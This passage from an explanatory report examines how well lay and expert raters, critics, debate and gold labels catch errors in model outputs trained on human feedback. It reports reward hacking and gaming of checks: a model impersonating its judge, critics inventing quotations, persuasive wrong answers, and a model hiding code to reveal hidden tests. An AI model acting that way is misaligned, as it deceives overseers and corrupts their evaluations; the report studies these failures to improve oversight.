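| Advanced | 33% | 7% |
| Expert | 56% | 17% |

On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the evaluators' agreement was 0.94 on which answer was better and 0.49 on which answers contained errors. A beginner's preference was enough to tell which source was better overall, at least when the gap was this wide, but not whether a particular answer was safe to follow. More experience did not reliably mean finding more errors, since the advanced evaluator flagged fewer than the beginner. There was no independent answer key, so some of the expert's extra flags may be mistakes.

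Laypeople may fail to distinguish between models. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople and five physicians rated chatbots' answers to patients' questions. The laypeople rated all the models favourably, with little difference between them. They tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians considered those answers more accurate and complete. For Gemini, they tended to trust more accurate answers more. With so few raters, these correlations are suggestive at best. But if the ChatGPT pattern is real, a developer who rewards ease of reading may be penalising accuracy.

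*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of asking experts for their judgment. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did 30 tasks of the kind that large law firms handle, such as revising an indemnification clause, following prompts that asked for excellent, good or intermediate work. Then 51 practising lawyers with 3 to 35 years of experience judged the outputs. On some tasks they scored each output against a rubric, a checklist written by other legal experts, and on others they chose the better of two outputs.

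In direct comparisons, the lawyers chose the output that was meant to be better 66.9% of the time. Their rubric scores favoured it 54.2% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The comparisons took a median of 1.9 minutes, and the rubric took 4.7.

However, the lawyers may have relied partly on length. The outputs meant to be better were usually longer, so Yang and colleagues regenerated the weaker output in 300 comparisons to reverse which one was longer. They estimate that about two thirds of the lawyers' 17-point advantage over chance was associated with length, which leaves roughly 6 points that were not. This need not be a bias, since a legal memo that covers more edge cases will be longer for good reason. Still, voters on Chatbot Arena also respond to length. The experiment can't show how much legal training helped, because it included no lay raters and measured how well lawyers detected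 a difference that a prompt had created.

For code, the evidence is thinner. Kabir's study, described earlier, found no significant effect of expertise, but it was very small.

### More time and better sources

Wen's reading task is based on the QuALITY dataset. Pang and colleagues, who built it, reported in 2022 that annotators under a tight time limit could answer only about half of its questions, while people without that limit were right 93.5% of the time. These people answered the questions themselves rather than judging a model's answers, but the result helps explain why Wen's readers were close to chance.

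Raters don't always use the time they are given. The lawyers in Yang's study had up to 20 minutes per evaluation and typically used less than five, while the readers in Wen's study used their full three minutes. Raising a time limit should help most when raters are already reaching it.

Access to relevant source text can help people even when they have little time. In a 2022 experiment, Parrish and colleagues asked people to answer QuALITY questions without reading the full passage. Short excerpts that someone else had picked from the passage made them more accurate, but an argument for each answer did not.

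Sources can also help a language model grade answers. Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care*, built a chatbot for pregnant women in India and used a model to grade its answers. At first the grader agreed with medical experts only 68.3% of the time. It marked down answers that admitted uncertainty, rewarded fluent but unsupported claims, and treated India-specific guidelines as errors. Agreement improved substantially after the researchers gave it the guideline passages that the chatbot had retrieved and told it to check claims against them. Because they changed the information and the instructions together, we can't attribute the improvement to the information alone.

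No published experiment appears to have given raters different amounts of time or different sources for judging outputs from before and after training on human feedback, and scored their judgments against gold labels. Researchers could test the effect of time on Wen's saved outputs by giving new readers three minutes, fifteen minutes or no limit. If readers with enough time caught the trained model's errors as easily as the starting model's, time pressure was the main reason training had made errors harder to catch. If a gap remained, part of the cause was something that extra time doesn't fix, such as readers' trust in a coherent argument.

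### Critiques

Someone who can't find an error may still recognise it when it is pointed out. Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained language models to imitate critiques written by people, then showed the models' critiques to people checking summaries, who found about 50% more flaws with this help. The critiques helped with summaries by models, summaries by people, and summaries that people had written to be misleading. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, although the measurements suggested that even they left relevant knowledge out.

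*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024), also from OpenAI, extended the idea to code by using RLHF to train a language model as a critic. Contractors inserted bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug, which gave the researchers known errors to train and test the critic on. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the critic's comments to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time, and the critic caught more bugs than the reviewers did.

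The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that raters had called flawless. Although it had been trained on code, it found hundreds of errors in these tasks, most of which did not involve code. This is unusually direct evidence that raters' mistakes get into a real product's training data. It does not show how common the mistakes are, because the critic's findings are not a random sample of the data.

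Critic models also report bugs that don't exist, and a reviewer who trusts them may reject good code. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors working with a critic model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones.

When raters judge more accurately, a model's approval rate can fall even though the model has not changed. In the earlier example of 100 answers, 50 of them right, approval after training was 67.5% and the evaluation error rate was 47.5%. Suppose a critic helps the raters reject most wrong answers, so that they accept 25% of them instead of 65%, but its false alarms also make them accept fewer right answers, 60% instead of 70%. Approval falls to 42.5% and the error rate to 32.5%. A developer who introduces critiques between two versions of a model therefore needs to have the assisted raters judge both versions. Otherwise the newer one may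 seem worse even if it is not.

### Debate and sandwiching

A critique comes from one source, which may be mistaken or misleading. In debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge decides between them. Proponents hope that an opponent can expose a false claim more easily than the judge could notice it alone.

In the study by Khan and colleagues, judges answered questions about a story they could not see. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time without any help. A language model acting as judge was right 76% of the time after a debate and 48% without help. Selecting more persuasive arguments made the judge more accurate when two models argued against each other, but less accurate when only one model argued. The debaters had read the story and could quote it, so part of the gain came from information the judges otherwise lacked.

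Other results are mixed. Parrish and colleagues found that human debaters did not significantly improve judges' accuracy, first in one-turn debates and then in two-turn debates. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people and 74% after talking to a single adviser who was assigned the wrong answer half the time. Debates between GPT-4 debaters did not help in the same way. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), results have also been mixed when the judge has the same information as the debaters, and a 2026 study found that debate without training helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

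Sandwiching is a way to test any of these methods, using a model that knows more than non-experts but less than experts. The non-experts use the model to answer questions or judge outputs, and researchers compare their answers or judgments with the experts'. If a method lets non-experts match the experts, it may also let experts supervise a model that knows more than they do, when no more knowledgeable group exists to check the result.

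Bowman and colleagues tried a simple version of sandwiching in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Participants answered difficult multiple-choice questions, and questions on QuALITY passages under a time limit, while chatting with an assistant they knew to be unreliable. The benchmarks' answers stood in for the experts. Participants with the assistant did substantially better than they did alone, and better than the assistant did alone. However, the assistant had not been trained to win these participants' approval. A sandwiching test on a model trained on the approval of the same kind of people would be harder, and more relevant here.

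### Debate during training

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the first large test of that harder situation, using language models in place of human judges. The "RLAIF" in their title stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the judgments that train another model.

The researchers trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems at the level of a demanding school competition. A weaker Gemini model, which did not change during training, voted eight times on whether each solution's final answer was right, and the share of favourable votes was the reward. In the debate version, the trained model also acted as critic, arguing against solutions it had written in other attempts, and the judge read both sides before voting. If the solver earned a reward of 0.75, the critic earned 0.25. The researchers used the true answers only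 to measure accuracy.

Without the critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The judge's verdicts also matched the truth less and less. The model learned to insert text that impersonated the judge or the critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained such text by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

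With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two extra points, because a developer without the true answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

Debate did not make the players honest. The researchers told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack them anyway because attacking earned more reward. In early trials without a word limit, the critic's comments grew longer and won almost every time, so the researchers capped them at 150 words or fewer. When they weakened the judge by removing its reasoning and limiting its replies to under fifty words, the critic often made up quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply in that setting restored much of the lost accuracy. Kenton and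 colleagues think that an unrestricted critic will probably exploit the judge. A parallel study by Wells and colleagues in 2026 found that debate training raised accuracy but also taught the critic to win with spurious objections.

Ordinary RLHF relies on comparisons, which can make a judge easier to exploit. The model learned to exploit the judge faster when the judge saw two solutions side by side instead of one, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. Yang's lawyers did better with comparisons than with rubrics, but no model had been trained against their judgments. A method that works well before such training may work worse once a model has learned what the judges like.

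People might see through text that impersonates a judge, but authoritative language and skipped steps, which Kenton's model also learned to use, might well fool them. No one has tested whether debate would protect human judges from these tactics, and mathematics is a favourable subject for debate because objections can be checked.

### The limits of expert judgment

Experts also disagree with one another. In Toral's study, chance-corrected agreement was 0.25 for the two professional translators and 0.13 for the non-experts. Freitag's Chinese-to-English professionals had equal workloads, yet the strictest found almost 80% more weighted error than the most lenient. Three clinicians who rated Jha's chatbot had an agreement of 0.45 on correctness and 0.14 on the quality of communication. These figures somewhat understate their agreement, because most answers scored near the top of a three-point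 scale, and 78% of the correctness scores were within half a point of the other clinicians' average.

Raters can agree more when the question is narrower. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), clinically trained raters of emotional-support replies reached agreement of 0.80 on how far a reply soothed the user and 0.69 on how far it reframed the problem.

Experts' performance can also change during a session. Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020) warn in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* that raters may improve with practice or get worse with fatigue, and that both effects are probably present in their data.

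Expert judgments are expensive. Yang and colleagues value their lawyers' time at about $48,500 for 3,069 judgments, or about $16 each, although many of the lawyers worked for free. In *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (2025), 47,320 crowd judgments of pairs of answers cost $3,672.54, or about 8 cents each. The tasks were not equally demanding, so these figures overstate the premium for expertise. Developers also need many judgments to compare models reliably. Freitag and colleagues estimate that a stable ranking of translation systems takes 951 professional ratings per system for English to German, and 3,720 for Chinese to English.

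Expert judgments are even scarcer when experts are matched to questions in their own field. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) includes 600 comparisons on questions assigned to annotators at random, but 60 on questions that annotators chose as closest to their expertise and 75 on questions they had written themselves.

The more basic limit appears when developers use expert ratings for training. In the earlier example with three kinds of answer, 20% of a model's answers were convincing errors, which raters slightly preferred to correct answers. Suppose experts see through three quarters of those errors and score them like plain ones. Only 5% of the answers still fool them. Training with strength β then gives these results:

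| β | Correct, trained on lay ratings | Errors that fool laypeople | Correct, trained on expert ratings | Errors that fool the experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 40% | 20% | 40% | 5% |
| 2 | 53% | 40% | 73% | 14% |
| 4 | 47% | 52% | 77% | 21% |
| 10 | 21% | 79% | 52% | 48% |

Training on expert ratings produces a much better model at every strength of optimisation and delays the point where correctness starts to fall. But the errors that experts miss still grow, from 5% of answers to 48% under the strongest optimisation. If the same experts, or others working under the same limits, then evaluate the model, they will accept those errors. Expert evaluation is therefore a check on a model trained by non-experts, but for a model trained by experts it misses the same errors as the training did, as the crowd's evaluation did for a model trained by the crowd. Finding the remaining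 errors takes judges with information or time that the trainers lacked, such as specialists who have the patient's records or a week to test the code.

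## What checking against the right answer changes

Judges who know more than the trainers catch errors that the trainers missed. Gold labels are the strongest check of this kind, because they establish whether an answer is right without depending on whether it persuades anyone. Developers can use them to score or train a model, or to evaluate its raters.

### Better answers or more convincing ones

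In the example of 100 answers, approval could rise by the same amount because wrong answers became more convincing, right answers became easier to recognise, or more answers were right. Gold labels alone can identify the last case. To tell the other two apart, a developer also needs the raters' verdicts on the same answers. The model has become more persuasive if raters accept a larger share of its wrong answers than before, and clearer if they accept a larger share of its right ones.

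Comparing ratings with the right answers measures the raters as well as the model. It shows how often each person accepts correct answers and how often they accept wrong ones, so a developer can find the raters who approve almost everything. Developers can also mix answers with gold labels into ordinary rating work as a hidden test. But the test covers only the kinds of error it contains, so if developers wrote its items before training, raters can keep passing it and still miss the errors that training has since produced.

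### Training on the right answer

Wen and colleagues also trained their models on the true reward. The reading model earned a reward only for choosing the right answer, and the programming model only for a program that passed every test. People then judged the outputs for 160 of the 250 questions from the main experiment.

Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or even fell. In the main experiment, approval had risen by 6 to 14 points while correctness barely changed. A developer who compared the models by approval alone would therefore have chosen the models that had learned to persuade over those that had learned to answer correctly.

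In the reading task, the reward depended only on which answer the model chose, not on its argument. The arguments stayed unconvincing, and many evaluators answered "unsure", which the researchers counted as a rejection. In programming, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence matched the truth better. The false positive rate rose much less than it had under the flawed rewards, but the 160 questions probably include fewer than 100 wrong answers per model, too few to rule out a modest rise. The cut stories that Chandna and colleagues found may also have distorted the reading result.

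### Right answers that people cannot check

Rewarding a model for right answers doesn't make those answers easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied this at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using GPT-4-family models and grade-school math problems. They call a solution legible if a person can follow it well enough to spot any error.

One model, trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers, became much better at solving the problems, but its solutions became harder to read. It began to solve each problem in several ways within one solution, and later in training its text was largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. Clear and garbled solutions received the same reward, and only a small penalty for drifting from the starting model discouraged changes in style.

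To measure legibility, the researchers had 75 contractors judge solutions from several stages of training, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. Each person saw an equal mix of right and wrong solutions and worked at most four hours, to limit practice and fatigue. The researchers dropped four people who did no better than chance and collected 15,983 judgments. Contractors could reliably tell right from wrong among solutions the model wrote before the training, but were slower and less accurate on those it wrote afterwards. They lost the most accuracy on problems that the model could not reliably solve. OpenAI's summary, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that they made nearly twice as many errors after the training.

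This training used no human preferences and did not reward the model for convincing anyone. Raters' error rates can therefore rise after training even when the model has not learned to exploit the raters. Unreadable text can also make raters reject right answers, so anyone looking for unintended sophistry needs to separate the false positive rate from the overall error rate. The finding also strengthens the case for a control model trained on the true answers.

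Some of the decline may also come from how the solutions were labelled. A program checked only the final answer, but contractors were told to judge whether the whole solution was valid. A contractor who rejected a garbled solution that ended in the right number was counted as wrong, despite arguably following the instructions.

### Training for solutions that can be checked

Kirchner and colleagues then rewarded the model for being checkable as well as right. Their method adapts the prover-verifier game, which Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021. The prover is the large model that writes solutions. The verifier is a much smaller model, with about a thousandth of the computing power spent on its initial training, which predicts whether a solution is correct. Each round has two stages:

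1. The researchers train the verifier on solutions whose correctness they know.
2. They train the prover in two roles. In the helpful role it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that the verifier finds convincing.

The verifier then trains on the sneaky solutions in the next round, so a trick that worked once stops working. Kirchner and colleagues found that later sneaky provers needed more training to find a new trick.

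The contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly from round to round, and by the end they judged them as well as they had judged the starting model's, even though no person had supplied any of the reward. Solutions that a small model could check were also easier for people in a hurry to check. The evidence that sneaky solutions also became harder for people to catch is weaker. It comes from a pilot with ten contractors who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

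Training for checkability kept only about half of the accuracy gain that training for correctness alone had produced, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the accuracies as about 60% with checkability training and about 80% with correctness training alone.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried a variant closer to ordinary RLHF, which rewarded the prover only with the verifier's score. They trained the prover until its accuracy fell below 20%, added its right and wrong solutions to the verifier's training data, and started again. The collapse generally came later in each new round, and with a large enough verifier it eventually stopped happening within the 8,000 training steps they allowed. Retraining the verifier helped because gold labels mark a convincing error as wrong, which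 new comparisons from the same raters would not do. Contractors were not significantly better at judging the solutions from later rounds, but this result comes from the same flawed pilot.

Kim and Lee tried to avoid the tax by dividing the work between two models. A solver learns only to get the right answer, and a translator rewrites its solution in a form that a small verifier can check, keeping the same answer. They used Llama-2-7B-chat for both and Qwen2-1.5B, a smaller model, as the verifier:

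| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to be correct and checkable | 22.3% |

The tax may be smaller than the low score in the last row suggests. Kim and Lee say that their single model had no room to reason before writing its proof, and that this could be another main cause of its poor accuracy. The sample outputs they looked at were shorter and more structured, but testing legibility requires checking whether people judge the outputs correctly, and they ran no human evaluation.

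A translator also has to rewrite the wrong answers, which are 43% of the total here. If it were rewarded only for convincing the verifier, it would learn to make those persuasive too. Kim and Lee's reward discourages the most convincing versions of wrong answers, which is possible only because they knew the right answers.

### How to test whether errors have become more convincing

A developer who has gold labels for some tasks can look for unintended sophistry directly:

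1. Have the model from before training and the model from after it answer the same questions, and check both sets of answers against the gold labels.
2. Keep the questions that both models got wrong, and mix in about as many right answers, so that raters can't succeed by rejecting everything.
3. Remove anything that identifies the model, shuffle the answers, and show each rater any given question only once.
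4. Compare the share of wrong answers that raters accept from each model.

Keeping only the questions that both models got wrong has a further benefit when each question has two options, as in Wen's reading task. Both models must have chosen the same wrong option, so any difference in how often raters accept their answers must come from the arguments. This doesn't hold for programming tasks, because two wrong programs can differ in many ways.

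The number of wrong answers needed per model depends on the size of the rise. For false positive rates p₁ before training and p₂ after it, with p̄ as their average, the usual formula is

n = [1.96 · √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a rise or fall that isn't there, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of finding one that is. For a rise from 41% to 65%, the top of the fraction is about 3.84 and the bottom is 0.0576, which gives 67. Smaller rises need far more:

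| False positive rate before and after | Wrong answers needed per model |
|---|---|
| 41% → 65% | 67 |
| 29.6% → 47.9% | about 110 |
| 41% → 51% | about 390 |
| 41% → 46% | about 1,540 |

Wen and colleagues had about 100 wrong answers per model in each setup. That was enough to detect the rise they found in reading and roughly borderline for the one in programming. With that many, they would usually have missed a rise of ten points.

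The formula assumes that the judgments are independent. If separate groups of raters judge the two models, each rater judges 20 wrong answers, and the correlation within a rater's verdicts is 0.05, the Kish design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. This raises the 67 to about 131. Having every rater judge equal numbers from both models largely avoids this increase, because a lenient rater then raises both rates.

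Detecting a ten-point rise is still practical. With 390 wrong and 390 right answers from each of the two models, raters make 1,560 judgments, which take 78 hours at three minutes each. Gathering the wrong answers may be harder. If a model is right 95% of the time, a developer must check about 7,800 answers against gold labels to find 390 wrong ones, and even more to find questions that both models got wrong. A program can do this quickly if the labels are test results or known solutions, but not if each label needs an expert.

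This test shows whether errors became more convincing to one pool of raters. To learn whether the match between trainers and evaluators is to blame, a developer has to cross the pools with the models. Suppose one model trains on the judgments of hurried generalists and another on those of specialists, and both pools then judge both models and the starting model. The pattern of false positive rates for the model trained on generalists would be informative:

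| Rise among generalists | Rise among specialists | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Small or none | The model exploits limits that the generalists share, and evaluation by specialists would catch it |
| Large | Large | The errors fool almost anyone who lacks the right answer |
| Small or none | Small or none | Training on approval did not make errors more convincing |

A developer can run the reverse comparison with the model trained on specialists' judgments, checking whether specialists accept more of its errors than generalists do. To show that one pool's rise exceeds the other's by 24 points, the developer needs about 130 wrong answers for each combination of pool and model, about twice as many as for a single comparison.

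### Why raters must be measured again after training

Gold labels are expensive, so it is tempting to measure the raters once and then correct every later approval rate. If raters accept a share a of right answers and a share w of wrong ones, solving the identity for approval gives

correctness = (approval − w) / (a − w)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to correct the results of an imperfect diagnostic test. In the example of 100 answers, raters accepted 70% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones before training, for an overall approval rate of 55%. The formula gives (0.55 − 0.40) / (0.70 − 0.40) = 50%, the actual share of right answers.

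After training, approval is 67.5%. With the old acceptance rates, the formula gives (0.675 − 0.40) / (0.70 − 0.40), or about 92% correct, when the true share is still 50%. This estimate is further from the truth than the raw approval rate, because the formula counts the whole rise in approval as an increase in correct answers. With the new acceptance rate of 65% for wrong answers, the formula gives (0.675 − 0.65) / (0.70 − 0.65) = 50%, which matches the true share.

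Acceptance rates depend on both the raters and the outputs, so they can change even when the raters don't. Kirchner's contractors all had the same instructions and time limit, but their accuracy still depended on the stage of training each solution came from. A new prompt, a new subject or longer answers could also shift the rates.

Even if the developer measures a and w again after training, the estimate of correctness can be unreliable because the gap between them has shrunk. In the example, the gap was 30 points before training, so an error of one point in approval became an error of about 3 points in estimated correctness. After training the gap is 5 points, and the same error becomes 20 points. If the developer re-measures w on 67 wrong answers, the result would typically be off by about 6 points, which is more than the gap. If w exceeds a, as it seems to have done for Wen's readers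 with the task-specific reward, a higher approval rate implies fewer right answers.

The formula is therefore most useful when raters can still tell right answers from wrong ones. If they accept 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, a one-point error in the approval rate shifts the accuracy estimate by only 1.4 points, and a small sample of gold labels can correct a large number of cheap ratings. When the two acceptance rates are nearly equal, the ratings contain almost no information about correctness, and the developer gets a better estimate by counting right answers directly in the labeled sample.

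### Right for bad reasons, or with no label at all

Most gold labels cover only the final answer. In Wen's reading task, a model that guesses is right half the time, and a right guess supported by an invented quotation counts as correct. A rater who approves that answer is also scored as correct, even though a reader who repeats the quotation would spread a falsehood. This may hardly matter for a multiple-choice question, but it matters for a medical recommendation because the doctor relies on the reasons to decide whether the advice fits a particular patient.

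Many tasks have no right answer available to check against. Kirchner and colleagues expect their method to be less relevant where right answers are too hard or expensive to collect. They suggest that a model trained to be legible on problems with known answers might stay legible on others, but they used one dataset and did not test this. Sandwiching uses experts' judgments in place of known answers. In some cases the right answer becomes clear later, as when a purchase turns out to be unsuitable or a forecast fails.

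A developer can also measure how often raters accept wrong answers on tasks with labels and assume that the rate is similar elsewhere. That assumption is weak because tasks with labels, such as code and arithmetic, have answers that a program can verify, and they also give a careful rater something to check. Raters may accept wrong answers more often on legal or historical questions.

### Tests are stand-ins too

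For code, the gold label is usually a set of tests, and tests can misjudge a program, as raters can. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the report or request and the original code, writes a change, and passes if hidden tests succeed. OpenAI created this version in 2024 to remove unfair problems. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidates.

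OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation. One test imported a function by a name that was not in the problem description, so correct solutions that used another name failed. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

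That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If all of them are effectively impossible to pass honestly, the highest honest score is about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the preceding six months, so much of the remaining gap to 100% may have come from errors in the tests.

Other errors inflated the scores. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text word for word for some tasks, which means that those tasks were in their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not, and the model's reasoning showed knowledge of that parameter from the project's later release notes.

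OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Leading models' scores on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI then audited that benchmark in a similar way. The research group Epoch AI labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on the page where it publishes its own test results.

Faulty tests can also produce a false finding of sophistry. Suppose raters accept 70% of correct programs and 40% of incorrect ones. If a fifth of the programs that fail the tests are correct, the measured false positive rate, which is the share of failing programs that raters accept, is 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 40% = 46%. If training then improves the model so that half of the failing programs are correct but use names the tests don't expect, the measured rate rises to 55%, although raters are no more likely to accept an incorrect program.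 Before concluding that raters have been fooled, researchers should have experts examine a sample of the accepted programs that failed the tests.

A model can also pass a test without doing the task. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found this when it measured the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the evaluation or using a strategy that the task forbids, and GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

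| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, even though all of them come from the same attempts at the same tasks. METR considers none of them robust. Its standard method is the most sensible of the three, since a user who wants working software gains nothing from a program that found the test answers. But someone still has to decide which attempts were cheating, and undetected cheating counts as success in every row.
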